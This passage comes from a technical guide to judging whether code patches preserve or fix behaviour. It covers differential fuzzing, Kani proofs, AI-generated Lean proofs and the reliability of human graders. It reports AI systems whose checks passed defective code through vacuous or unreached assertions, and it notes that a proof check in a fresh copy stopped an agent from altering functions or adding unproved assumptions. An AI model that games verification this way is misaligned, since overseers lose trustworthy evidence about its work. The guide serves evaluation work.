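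To catch a misreading, a second person can work out the expected values from the requirement without seeing the first person's answers or the patch. If one of them had written 14 for the shift and the other 28, the evaluator would have known before grading any patches that the requirement was unclear. The evaluator could then ask the program's author, accept both values or record an uncertain verdict.

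## Comparing the old and new versions on generated inputs, or by proof

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what they do. One version serves as the oracle, so an evaluator can try thousands of inputs without working out the expected results by hand.

The old program can serve as the oracle wherever a patch should preserve behaviour, as the original C program does for a translation from C to Rust. Where a bug fix should change behaviour, a reference patch can serve instead, if one exists.

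### Running both versions

1. Choose the inputs. Use only inputs that the program should accept, according to its types, its documentation and the code that calls it.
2. Run both versions on each input, starting from the same state: the same files, settings, random seed and clock.
3. Compare everything that a user or caller could observe. This includes return values, printed output, errors, exit codes, changed files and whether the program finishes.
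4. Repeat the runs. If one version disagrees with itself on the same input, a difference between the two versions means little.
5. Inspect each difference. Cut the input down to the smallest one that still shows it, find the cause in the code and check the requirement.
6. Plant some bugs in the patched version and see whether the comparison catches them.

Step 3 can easily compare too little. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a refactoring in an Apache Java project. The old code copied some text tokens into a new list and returned it, while the new code returned a list that shares its storage with the program's own array. The two lists have the same contents, so comparing their contents doesn't reveal the difference. But adding a token to the new version's list throws an exception, and replacing a token also changes the program's internal data. To find these differences,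 the comparison has to add and replace tokens in the returned list, as a caller might.

Poorly chosen inputs are a more common problem, at least among AI systems that translate C to Rust. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) found 160 defects in the published output of 11 such systems, with at least one from each. One translation of `tail`, a command that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. In 81 cases, the check included no comparison on an input that would have revealed the defect. In three others, it included one but covered only part of the output.

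### Generating the inputs

A fuzzer generates inputs, usually by making random changes to existing ones. Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as cargo-fuzz for Rust and Atheris for Python, track which parts of the program run and keep any input that reaches new code as a starting point for further changes. Most fuzzing looks for crashes, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a function that charges 5 for shipping instead of 0 runs without any error, but comparing its output with another version's can reveal the difference.

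In property-based testing, a person specifies which values to generate and a property that should hold for all of them. If a value breaks the property, the testing library looks for a simpler one that also breaks it. This test uses proptest, a Rust library, to check that a fix to the shipping rule leaves other orders alone:

```rust
proptest! {
    #[test]
    fn other_orders_unchanged(total in 0u32..=100) {
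        prop_assume!(total != 50);
        prop_assert_eq!(new::shipping(total), old::shipping(total));
    }
}
```

The test excludes 50 because the old program is wrong there, so that value still needs a test based on the requirement. The `==` patch from the first example is wrong for half of the remaining values, so proptest would find a failure almost immediately.

The generated values must also meet the program's preconditions, the conditions its callers have to satisfy. If a function's documentation requires a sorted list, a patch can replace a slow search with a binary search, and a different result on an unsorted list is not a fault. Hassnain shows that invalid inputs can cause many false alarms. The fuzzing check of VERT, one of the 11 systems, ran for 30 seconds per function and reported failures for 24 of 36 defective functions. Only six of those reports showed a real difference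 on an input for which the C program's behaviour is defined.

### How often AI refactorings change behaviour

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often language models change a program's behaviour when they should only refactor it. They gave six models 364 short Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, and asked each model once to simplify each program and once to make it faster. In both prompts, they told the model to return the code unchanged if it could not edit it safely.

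This gave 4,368 refactorings. The researchers removed those that timed out or did not compile, which left 3,538. They then used Atheris to run each refactoring and its original on 2,000 generated inputs for a single function, or 1,000 for a whole program. GPT-4 had inferred the constraints on valid inputs for an earlier study, and people had checked them. The researchers classified a refactoring as not equivalent if they found a single mismatch.

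| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Not equivalent | Of these, passed the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7%) |

The rate of non-equivalent refactorings ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was roughly 26% both for simplifying code and for optimising it. APPS has by far the most tests per problem, yet they missed a slightly larger share of the changes than the other benchmarks' tests did, perhaps because many APPS tests run the same paths through the code.

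The 21.7% is the share of non-equivalent refactorings that passed the tests. An evaluator who knows only that a refactoring passed needs the share of passing refactorings that are not equivalent. If every refactoring that matched its original also passed the tests, that share is 202 out of 2,807, or about 7%.

Five of the six models date from 2023 or 2024, and current models would probably do much better. Dristi and Dwyer counted code that a model returned unchanged as equivalent, so the rate of behaviour changes among real edits may be higher. Some of the timeouts they removed may have been infinite loops, which are also changes in behaviour. However, they left a closer look at the mismatches that the tests missed to future work, so it is unclear how many of the 202 would matter to a user.

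### When the two versions disagree

If refactored code behaves differently from the original on a valid input, the difference is normally a fault, because refactoring should not change behavior. A difference between a candidate bug fix and the reference patch is harder to interpret. Either patch may be wrong, or the requirement may allow both results.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 patches that three AI systems wrote and SWE-bench Verified accepted. They first ran the projects' full test suites, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. They then used their own tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences from the reference patches.

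PatchDiff finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It prompts GPT-4o mini with one such function and both patches to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To filter out flaky tests, it runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

A test that fails on 3% of runs with either patch would still get through this filter about half the time. Requiring the test to fail on all 20 runs with the other patch would exclude nearly all such tests, but also real differences that show up only on some runs.

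| Accepted patches | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the developers' wider tests | 68 | 7.8% |
| Differed from the reference patch on a PatchDiff test | 260 | 29.6% |
| Both | 45 | 5.1% |
| At least one of these | 283 | 32.3% |
| Total | 877 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not tell whether the other 51 were correct.

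Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, six fixed only part of it, three included an unrelated change, and two had plain coding errors. One of the 22 was a patch for SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, which was rejecting valid points as having imaginary coordinates when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The AI patch skipped the coordinate check whenever that setting was off. The generated test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch rejected and the AI patch did not, so the AI patch had skipped a check that should still apply.

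Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue. For the other two, the generated test used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

The uncertain cases usually depended on a detail that the issue did not specify. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures in Python's pickle format. The AI patch saved a figure without its canvas, the object that draws it, and left the canvas empty after loading, whereas the canvas was still available with the reference patch. The only request in the issue was to fix the error, so the issue does not show whether the AI patch is correct.

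If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are incorrect. Adding the 23 that failed the wider tests without differing on a PatchDiff test gives 97, or 11% of all the accepted patches. That estimate counts every uncertain patch as acceptable. If all the uncertain patches were wrong, the figure would be 31%. More hand-checking might not narrow this range much, because the missing information is about what users wanted.

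Half of the 22 incorrect patches also failed the developers' wider tests, so running the full suite first would have caught those with little effort. PatchDiff's targeted approach was important for finding the rest. Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. PatchDiff found differences in 56 patches and the other tools found none, largely because they often failed to produce any tests.

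### When no difference appears

Suppose that a share p of inputs exposes a difference. The probability that n independent random inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that expose the difference | Missed by 1,000 inputs | Missed by 2,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | less than 0.001% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 14% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 82% | 29,956 |

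So even with 2,000 inputs, the chance of missing a difference that affects one input in 10,000 is 82%. If 2,000 inputs show no difference, the same formula lets an evaluator be 95% confident that p is below about 0.15%, because a larger p would have revealed a difference at least 95% of the time. For n inputs, this limit is approximately 3/n.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the inputs came from. The old shipping function and the corrected one differ only on an order of exactly 50. If a test draws 2,000 values from the whole range of `u32`, it has a 99.99995% chance of missing that order. If it draws them from 0 to 100, the chance of missing it is about two in a billion. The formula does not strictly apply to coverage-guided fuzzers, because each input they generate depends on earlier ones.

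Even a large set of generated inputs can leave out the one that reveals a difference. Syzygy, another of the systems in Hassnain's study, translated the compression program Zopfli. Syzygy's developers reported that the translation passed a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. By the approximation above, p should be below 0.0003%. But given an empty input, the translation writes nothing, while the C program writes a final block of data. The developers' test could not have found this difference because every input had at least 10 characters.

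Planting bugs, as in step 6, measures more directly what a comparison can find. Hassnain planted bugs one at a time, for example by replacing an arithmetic operator or changing a constant by one. The comparisons caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs, depending on the system. The 20% was for a set of Unix command-line tools, despite 8,574 test cases. Of the 935 missed bugs that might have changed behaviour, 619 were in code that no test case reached. In Hassnain's survey of 34 translation systems, only one system's developers reported testing their own check on translations known to be wrong.

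Ayub and colleagues measured the same weakness on real changes developers had made to Java projects. Their tool, SemaDiff, has a language model write tests and runs them on the code before and after a change. Renaming a method would normally stop the old tests from compiling, so SemaDiff tests unchanged code that calls the method indirectly, and writes such code if there is none. Three of the researchers had labelled 183 changes by hand. SemaDiff flagged 53 of the 95 that changed behaviour and none of the 88 that preserved it.

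A difference that SemaDiff found was therefore reliable, but finding none was much weaker evidence that behaviour was unchanged. The published rates imply that it reported no difference for 123 changes, 37 of which (30%) were labelled as changing behaviour. Some of the 37 may be due to a strict definition, because the researchers counted any added functionality as a change in behaviour, even making a private method public.

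### Proving that two versions match

A proof of equivalence covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. But no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For any program Q, we can write one program that returns 0 and another that runs Q and then returns 0. These two are equivalent exactly when Q finishes, so a general equivalence checker could also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Many individual pairs can still be proved equivalent, and tools can find some of these proofs automatically.

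#### A bounded check with Kani

Bounded model checking makes the problem decidable by limiting how many times each loop can run. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Rust model checker of the same name, which translates the code and its assertions into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input makes an assertion fail. A solver then searches for such an input.

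This example is based on a faulty translation that Hassnain found in VERT's published results. The original C function computes n(2n − 1), but the translation sums a series that equals n².

```rust
fn original(n: i32) -> i32 {
    n * (2 * n - 1)
}

fn translated(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut result = 0;
    for i in 1..=n {
        result += i * 2 - 1;
    }
    result
}

#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(10)]
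fn same_up_to_eight() {
    let n: i32 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n >= 0 && n <= 8);
    assert_eq!(original(n), translated(n));
}
```

Here `kani::any()` stands for every possible `i32`, `kani::assume` restricts it to the numbers from 0 to 8, and `unwind(10)` sets the limit on the loop. If the limit were too low for those inputs, Kani would report that the limit was too low instead of reporting success. This check fails because the functions return 6 and 4 for n = 2. A pass would have proved only that they agree from 0 to 8.

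VERT's own Kani check could not have found this fault. It ran the translation on the fixed value 12, allowed only 0 or 1 as the input for its copy of the original program, and never reached the assertion that compares the two. As a result, 21 defective translations passed what looked like a proof of equivalence over a small range. An evaluator can detect an unreached assertion by temporarily replacing it with `assert!(false)`. If the check still passes, Kani never reaches that line.

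Code without loops needs no such limit. If the proptest example for the shipping function used `kani::any()` instead of a range, it would cover all 4,294,967,295 order values other than 50. The `unnecessary_cast` edit from earlier would also be a good target if an arbitrary `u64` replaced the zero.

#### What a proof assumes

Every proof depends on its preconditions. Delmas and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make a proof pass without checking anything. For example, `kani::assume(false)` rules out every input, so every assertion holds. They advise reviewing assumptions as carefully as the code.

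A model checker may also replace library code with simplified models, which can be wrong or incomplete. *Decalage* (2026), a study of code from small language models, applied another bounded model checker, ESBMC, to generated C++. Most of the violations ESBMC reported were in its own library models, not in the generated code. The researchers excluded those violations and the functions that ESBMC did not support, so their results cover only part of the code.

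Solvers can run out of time even on short functions. Delmas and colleagues tried to verify a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, but the check had not finished after an hour. After they added a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, Kani verified the function in 0.54 seconds for inputs of any size. But the solver could not prove that the result divides both numbers, so they proved only that it is positive, which is also true of a function that always returns 1.

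Deductive verifiers such as Verus, Creusot and Prusti can prove much richer properties of Rust code without limiting the number of loop iterations, but someone has to write the specification, the loop invariants and often intermediate steps of the proof. This work has kept most teams from using them, though AI systems can now do much of it.

### How far AI-written proofs had come by late 2026

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, come closest to proving that AI patches preserve behaviour. They asked an AI agent to make functions faster and prove that each new version always gives the same result as the old one. The functions were written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs with a small kernel that checks every step of a proof. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent produced faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 short functions. In one case,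 it replaced an exponential-time search with a table of intermediate results and proved that the two versions always agree.

The agent also produced 92 proved rewrites in 17 applications that other agents had converted to Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. Those proofs cover only the Lean versions. The conversions were checked by differential testing, so a conversion mistake could remain in a function whose rewrite is proved correct. The method does not cover input and output, and it relies on Lean's compiler and runtime to preserve the proved behaviour. The optimised Lean applications averaged about 15% of the originals' speed, so few projects would switch to them.

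These results don't show how often an AI system could prove a given patch correct. The agent could choose a rewrite that it was able to prove correct, and in the applications it also chose which functions to work on, whereas an evaluator can't choose the patch. Ye and colleagues also point out that a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is just incomplete.

Other projects prove properties of Rust code without first rewriting the application by hand in Lean. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used automatic tools to translate production cryptographic code from Rust to Lean, where AI systems helped complete the proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on the cryptographic library in Windows. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced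 the largest of these efforts in November. Their *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof. The proofs verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions.

Cryptography suits this approach because published standards define what the code should compute. For ordinary software, the property proved may be much narrower than correctness. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. This is far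 stronger evidence than fuzzing could give, but it covers only those failures, so a shipping function that charged every customer 5,000 would also pass.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove. For a refactoring or a lint fix, it is mainly that the new program behaves like the old one, but a bug fix still needs someone to specify the new behaviour.

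An evaluator also has to check that an AI system proved the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean code from an AI system needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug. Ye and colleagues checked each proof in a fresh copy of the project, which stopped the agent from changing the original function, adding unproved assumptions, or running different code from the code in the proof.

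A patch can break a project's existing proofs without changing what the program does, for example by moving a few lines into a helper function. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests this by applying refactorings that Lean can certify as equivalent and checking whether the old proofs still work. A broken proof is therefore a reason to repair the proof or look for a counterexample, not to reject the patch.

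## Grading patches by hand and reaching consensus

After the tests and comparisons have run, someone often has to decide whether a difference in behaviour matters. RustAssistant used consensus grading for this, in which several people judge a patch and agree on one verdict through discussion. Human graders can apply knowledge that isn't in the tests, but they overlook faults and can persuade each other of a wrong answer.

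### A grading procedure

1. Write down the requirement and the possible verdicts before anyone sees a patch. Include rules for awkward cases, such as a fix that keeps the runtime behaviour but changes a public interface, which had its own place among RustAssistant's four categories.
2. Train the graders on patches from outside the sample, including wrong ones that pass the tests. If the graders apply the categories differently, revise the definitions and try again.
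3. Remove anything that shows who or what wrote the patch, including a model's explanation of it. Give each grader the patches in a different order, so that the same ones don't always come last.
4. Have each grader work alone, with a copy of the project that they can run.
5. Ask what the patch changes, and only then whether the requirement allows it.
6. Ask for a reason with every verdict. A rejection should include a counterexample where possible, meaning an input, the result that the requirement demands and the result that the patch gives.
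7. Allow an uncertain verdict, with a note of the information that would settle it.
8. Save the individual verdicts, and only then let the graders discuss them.

For the `==` patch to the shipping rule, a grader might write, "An order of 80 should ship free under the rule in the comment (50 or more), but with this patch shipping costs 5." Another grader can check that by running the function once, but would find "The condition looks wrong" much harder to check.

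A grader may accept a wrong patch because they missed the defect or because they noticed it and excused it, and step 5 separates the two. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as patch reviewers. At one effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. In those cases, the model may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour in question. Human graders can do the same, and a verdict of "correct" alone doesn't show whether they noticed the defect.

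The evidence for hiding authorship is mixed. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners to review human-written Python code in which some passages were falsely labelled as written by a language model. The practitioners looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, and 12 of them applied different criteria. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

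Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4% for a change written by a person. But in an experiment by Singh and others, which the paper also describes, labelling a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted it. More complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

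Hiding a patch's authorship from graders takes little effort and seems feasible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. The developers saw only short fragments, so a long patch with a model's typical comments may be easier to recognise.

### When to show the reference patch

A reference patch can help graders who don't know the project. But graders who see it first may judge the candidate by how closely it resembles the reference instead of by whether it meets the requirement. They may then distrust a valid fix in a different part of the code, or miss an error that both patches share, like the off-by-one error in the Linux fix.

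Psychologists call this kind of pull anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) gives Tversky and Kahneman's original definition, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. The value can even be irrelevant. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) describes an experiment in which programmers rated how easy code was to understand. A made-up score of either 4 or 8 appeared next to the code, and it significantly shifted their ratings.

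An experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) comes closer to patch grading. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted problems, from bugs to duplicated code. They reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a ChatGPT review that had found 42% of the problems on average. Their final reviews covered a median of 50% of the problems either way. The developers who had ChatGPT's review concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found barely any further problems.

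None of these experiments used reference patches, so the size of the effect on correctness verdicts is unknown. A cautious evaluator can have patches graded in two rounds. In the first, graders see the requirement, the old code and the candidate patch. In the second, they also see the reference patch and can change their verdicts, and the evaluator keeps both sets. If many verdicts change, the result depends heavily on the reference patch, and the evaluator can tell from the graders' reasons whether it revealed a real requirement or only a different style of fix. However, graders may anchor on their first verdicts. To help detect this, the evaluator can give a few patches to new graders who see the reference from the start.

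### How often reviewers miss wrong code

The clearest recent measurement of how well programmers judge correctness concerns AI-written assertions, not patches. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was right.

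| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged accurately | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when misjudged | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

The programmers did no better than chance when judging incorrect assertions. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and the researchers found no evidence that experience improved accuracy. The hardest example involved a function that returns the values two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion rejected it.

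These rates don't apply directly to patches, because graders can often run patches. But the experiment supports two of the steps above. Some assertions came with a comment that left out part of what the assertion checked. Programmers who saw these comments were more confident than those who saw none, but no more accurate. This is a reason to remove a model's explanation before grading.

The other step is to look for a counterexample. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. The programmers used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion. Programmers who don't suspect an error may therefore never look for a counterexample. An evaluator can ask graders to look for a counterexample to every patch before they accept it, although this study didn't test whether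 that helps.

People can miss defects even when they can run the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent sometimes introduced a defect that made the checks fail and sometimes one that passed them. Participants readily noticed the first kind but often missed the second, even when they felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. They were trying to finish a task, so graders whose only job is to find faults may do better.

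### Measuring agreement between graders

Raw agreement is the share of patches on which two graders give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially if both graders accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the graders would agree if each accepted and rejected the same number of patches as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

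Suppose that two graders judge 100 patches. They both accept 88, both reject 2 and split on the other 10, five each way.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Grader A rejects | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The observed agreement is (88 + 2) / 100 = 0.90. By chance, both would accept 0.93 × 0.93 of the patches and reject 0.07 × 0.07, so the expected agreement is 0.8698. Kappa is therefore

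(0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.23.

If all ten splits went the same way, it would be 0.26.

Kappa is low because bad patches are rare. Two graders who each accept 93 patches out of 100 will agree on about 87 by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. If they had both accepted the same 45 patches and both rejected another 45, the raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

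These graders agree about which patches to accept but have not shown that they can identify the bad ones. Each rejected seven patches, but only two were the same. Depending on how they settle the ten patches they disagree on, the share of incorrect patches could be anything from 2% to 12%. The low kappa doesn't prove that they graded carelessly, because with so few rejections its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Publishing all four counts lets readers check this. A further sample with more doubtful patches would show whether the graders can recognise a bad one.

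*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), the source of the 177 correct patches mentioned at the start, shows a similar pattern. The researchers began with 185 patches that the repair tools' authors had called correct, and had graders reassess 174 of them. The graders all agreed on 153 of the 174 (87.9%), but on only two of the six patches they judged incorrect.

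Kappa compares two graders, so researchers with a larger group often average it over all pairs. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and allows for missing verdicts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Evaluators should calculate agreement from the verdicts given before discussion, because agreement after a consensus meeting is 100% by design. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* does this for its classification of review comments. It reports a kappa of 0.20 for one category before adjudication and describes the resulting count as its least certain.

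### How well professional developers agree about patches

Le, Bao and colleagues (2019) ran the main direct test of patch grading in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*. They recruited 35 professional Java developers, with 3.5 years of experience on average, to grade 189 patches that eight older repair tools had written for 13 projects. Five developers graded each patch. They saw the reference patch, the candidate, the source files and the output of the failing tests, then answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent.

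| | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same verdict | 95 | 23 | 118 (62.4%) |
| The same, ignoring "I don't know" | 132 | 23 | 155 (82.0%) |
| A majority gave the same verdict | 152 | 35 | 187 (98.9%) |

The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.691. Alpha, which the researchers calculated without the "I don't know" answers, was 0.734. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

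For 37 of the 71 patches without a unanimous verdict, the developers fell short of unanimity only because at least one of them answered "I don't know". Developers spent longer on the patches they could not decide, which suggests that they weren't using that answer to save time. They contradicted each other more often on patches that the majority accepted. Of these 35 patches, 12 (34%) had at least one "incorrect" vote, whereas only about 13% of the rejected patches had a "correct" vote.

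Le and colleagues then compared the majority's verdicts with those of the researchers who had built the tools:

| Verdict of the tools' authors | Majority said incorrect | Majority said correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |

The verdicts matched for 166 of the 187 patches (88.8%), and the paper concludes that authors' labels are fairly reliable. Agreement was this high largely because many patches were plainly wrong. Tool papers report how many patches are correct, and the majority rejected 10 of the 43 (23%) that the authors had called correct. The authors may have been right about some of the ten, but the published success rates hold only if errors in the two directions cancel out, and the majority accepted only two patches that the authors had called incorrect.

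One of the disputed patches was for a stopwatch class. The developers' fix updates the variable `stopTime` only if the stopwatch is running, and the tool's patch updates it only if `stopTime` is still −1. These conditions are equivalent unless another method can set `stopTime` while the stopwatch runs. A grader has to read the rest of the class to check for such a method. A sequence of calls for which the two versions give different times would settle the dispute.

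The developers had little time for such work. Each had agreed to spend up to an hour grading 27 patches, or just over two minutes per patch. That is enough time to read a small patch but hardly enough to build and run a project. They may also have tired. In the pilot of Kaufman and Murali's experiment, participants began to lose attention after ten items. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, treat decision fatigue as one of the biases that can harm code review, and designed prototype tools to counter it. Short sessions are a simpler remedy, and repeating a few patches late in a session would show whether a grader's standards have drifted.

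The study's agreement figures measure only how well developers agree on whether two patches are equivalent, because the developers saw the reference patch from the start and had to compare the candidate with it. Developers might agree less about whether a patch resolves a vaguely written issue. Today's AI patches are also often longer than those in the study, and fewer of them are obviously wrong.

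### Majority vote, discussion or a separate adjudicator

Suppose five people grade the `==` patch. Four accept it, and the fifth rejects it with the order of 80 as a counterexample. A majority vote accepts the patch. In a discussion, the fifth grader can show the others the counterexample, and they can run it and reject the patch. An adjudicator who did not grade the patch can also reject it after reading all five records.

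| Method | What it preserves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Independent verdicts and the size of the majority | A sound objection that only one grader found |
| Discussion to consensus | Evidence that one grader found and the others can check | How far the graders disagreed at first, and whether some gave way to a senior colleague |
| Separate adjudicator | Independent verdicts and the reasons for them | One person's mistake, behind a label that looks settled |

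Majority voting corrects random slips well. If each of five graders independently has a 74% chance of judging a patch accurately, the majority will be right 89% of the time. But a vote can easily miss a fault that is hard to see. If each grader has only a 10% chance of noticing it, as with the assertion about the two lists, a majority will notice it less than 1% of the time, though at least one grader will notice it 41% of the time. A valid counterexample should therefore override any number of votes.

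Some disagreements disappear if graders look again. Le and colleagues emailed 11 developers who had voted against the majority and asked them to revisit the patch, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five changed their verdict to match the majority's. The researchers didn't ask anyone in the majority to look again, so it isn't known how many of those votes would have changed. Having every grader take a second look in private would correct slips without the social pressure of a meeting.

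After that, graders can discuss the patches they still disagree on, starting with the counterexamples. Cases that the evidence doesn't settle should stay uncertain. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the final labels along with the decision rules, the review process, and any counterexamples, disagreements, and uncertain cases.

Even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents review reports of software defects. Ten of its reviewers unanimously endorsed a report of a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but a single test showed that the flaw did not exist. Human graders who only read the code can make the same kind of mistake, and discussing the patch will make them more confident if they all start from the same wrong assumption.

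Running the code can show graders that they share a mistaken belief about what the program does, but not about what it should do. Outside graders do not have access to a project's unwritten specification, as Wu and colleagues point out about the developers in Le's study. Maintainers know more about it, but their decisions to merge a patch also depend on other things, such as style. If every grader assumed that the program with the invalid shift should return 28, discussion alone would never reveal that its author had wanted 14.

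## Where tests and human graders disagree about the same patches

Once an evaluator has both a test result and a human verdict for a patch, there are four possible combinations:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Probably correct, unless the tests and the readers missed the same fault | Misread intent, a broken interface or an untested path, or correct code that falls short of the project's standards |
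| Tests fail | A boundary value, an arithmetic slip or an interaction that readers missed, or a test that demands too much | Probably wrong |

This Rust function should average two ratings, but it fails when the ratings are high:

```rust
/// Average of two ratings, rounded down.
pub fn average(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 {
    (a + b) / 2
}

#[test]
fn averages() {
    assert_eq!(average(200, 100), 150);
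    assert_eq!(average(3, 5), 4);
}
```

A `u8` holds at most 255, so adding 200 and 100 overflows. One possible repair halves the ratings before adding them, with `a / 2 + b / 2`. With 3 and 5, each division drops a half, so the average comes out as 3 instead of 4. A reader could easily miss this and accept the patch, but the second assertion fails.

Another repair changes every `u8` in the function to `u16`, which can hold the sum. Both assertions pass, because Rust lets a bare number like `200` take either type. But `average` is public, and any program that passes it a `u8` variable will stop compiling. A maintainer who knows the callers would reject this patch.

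Neither kind of disagreement shows by itself which side is right. A maintainer could reject a correct version of `average` because Rust already has a `midpoint` method that does the same thing. Conversely, a test can fail a valid patch over an unstated detail, as happened with pylint's `get_annotation`.

### Maintainers reviewing patches that had passed the tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how maintainers judge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet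 4.5. The tasks covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who or what had written them. They had no test runs or linter output, because the projects' automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code. But METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, which could have made them less suspicious of the code's behaviour. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the AI systems to write any. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason.

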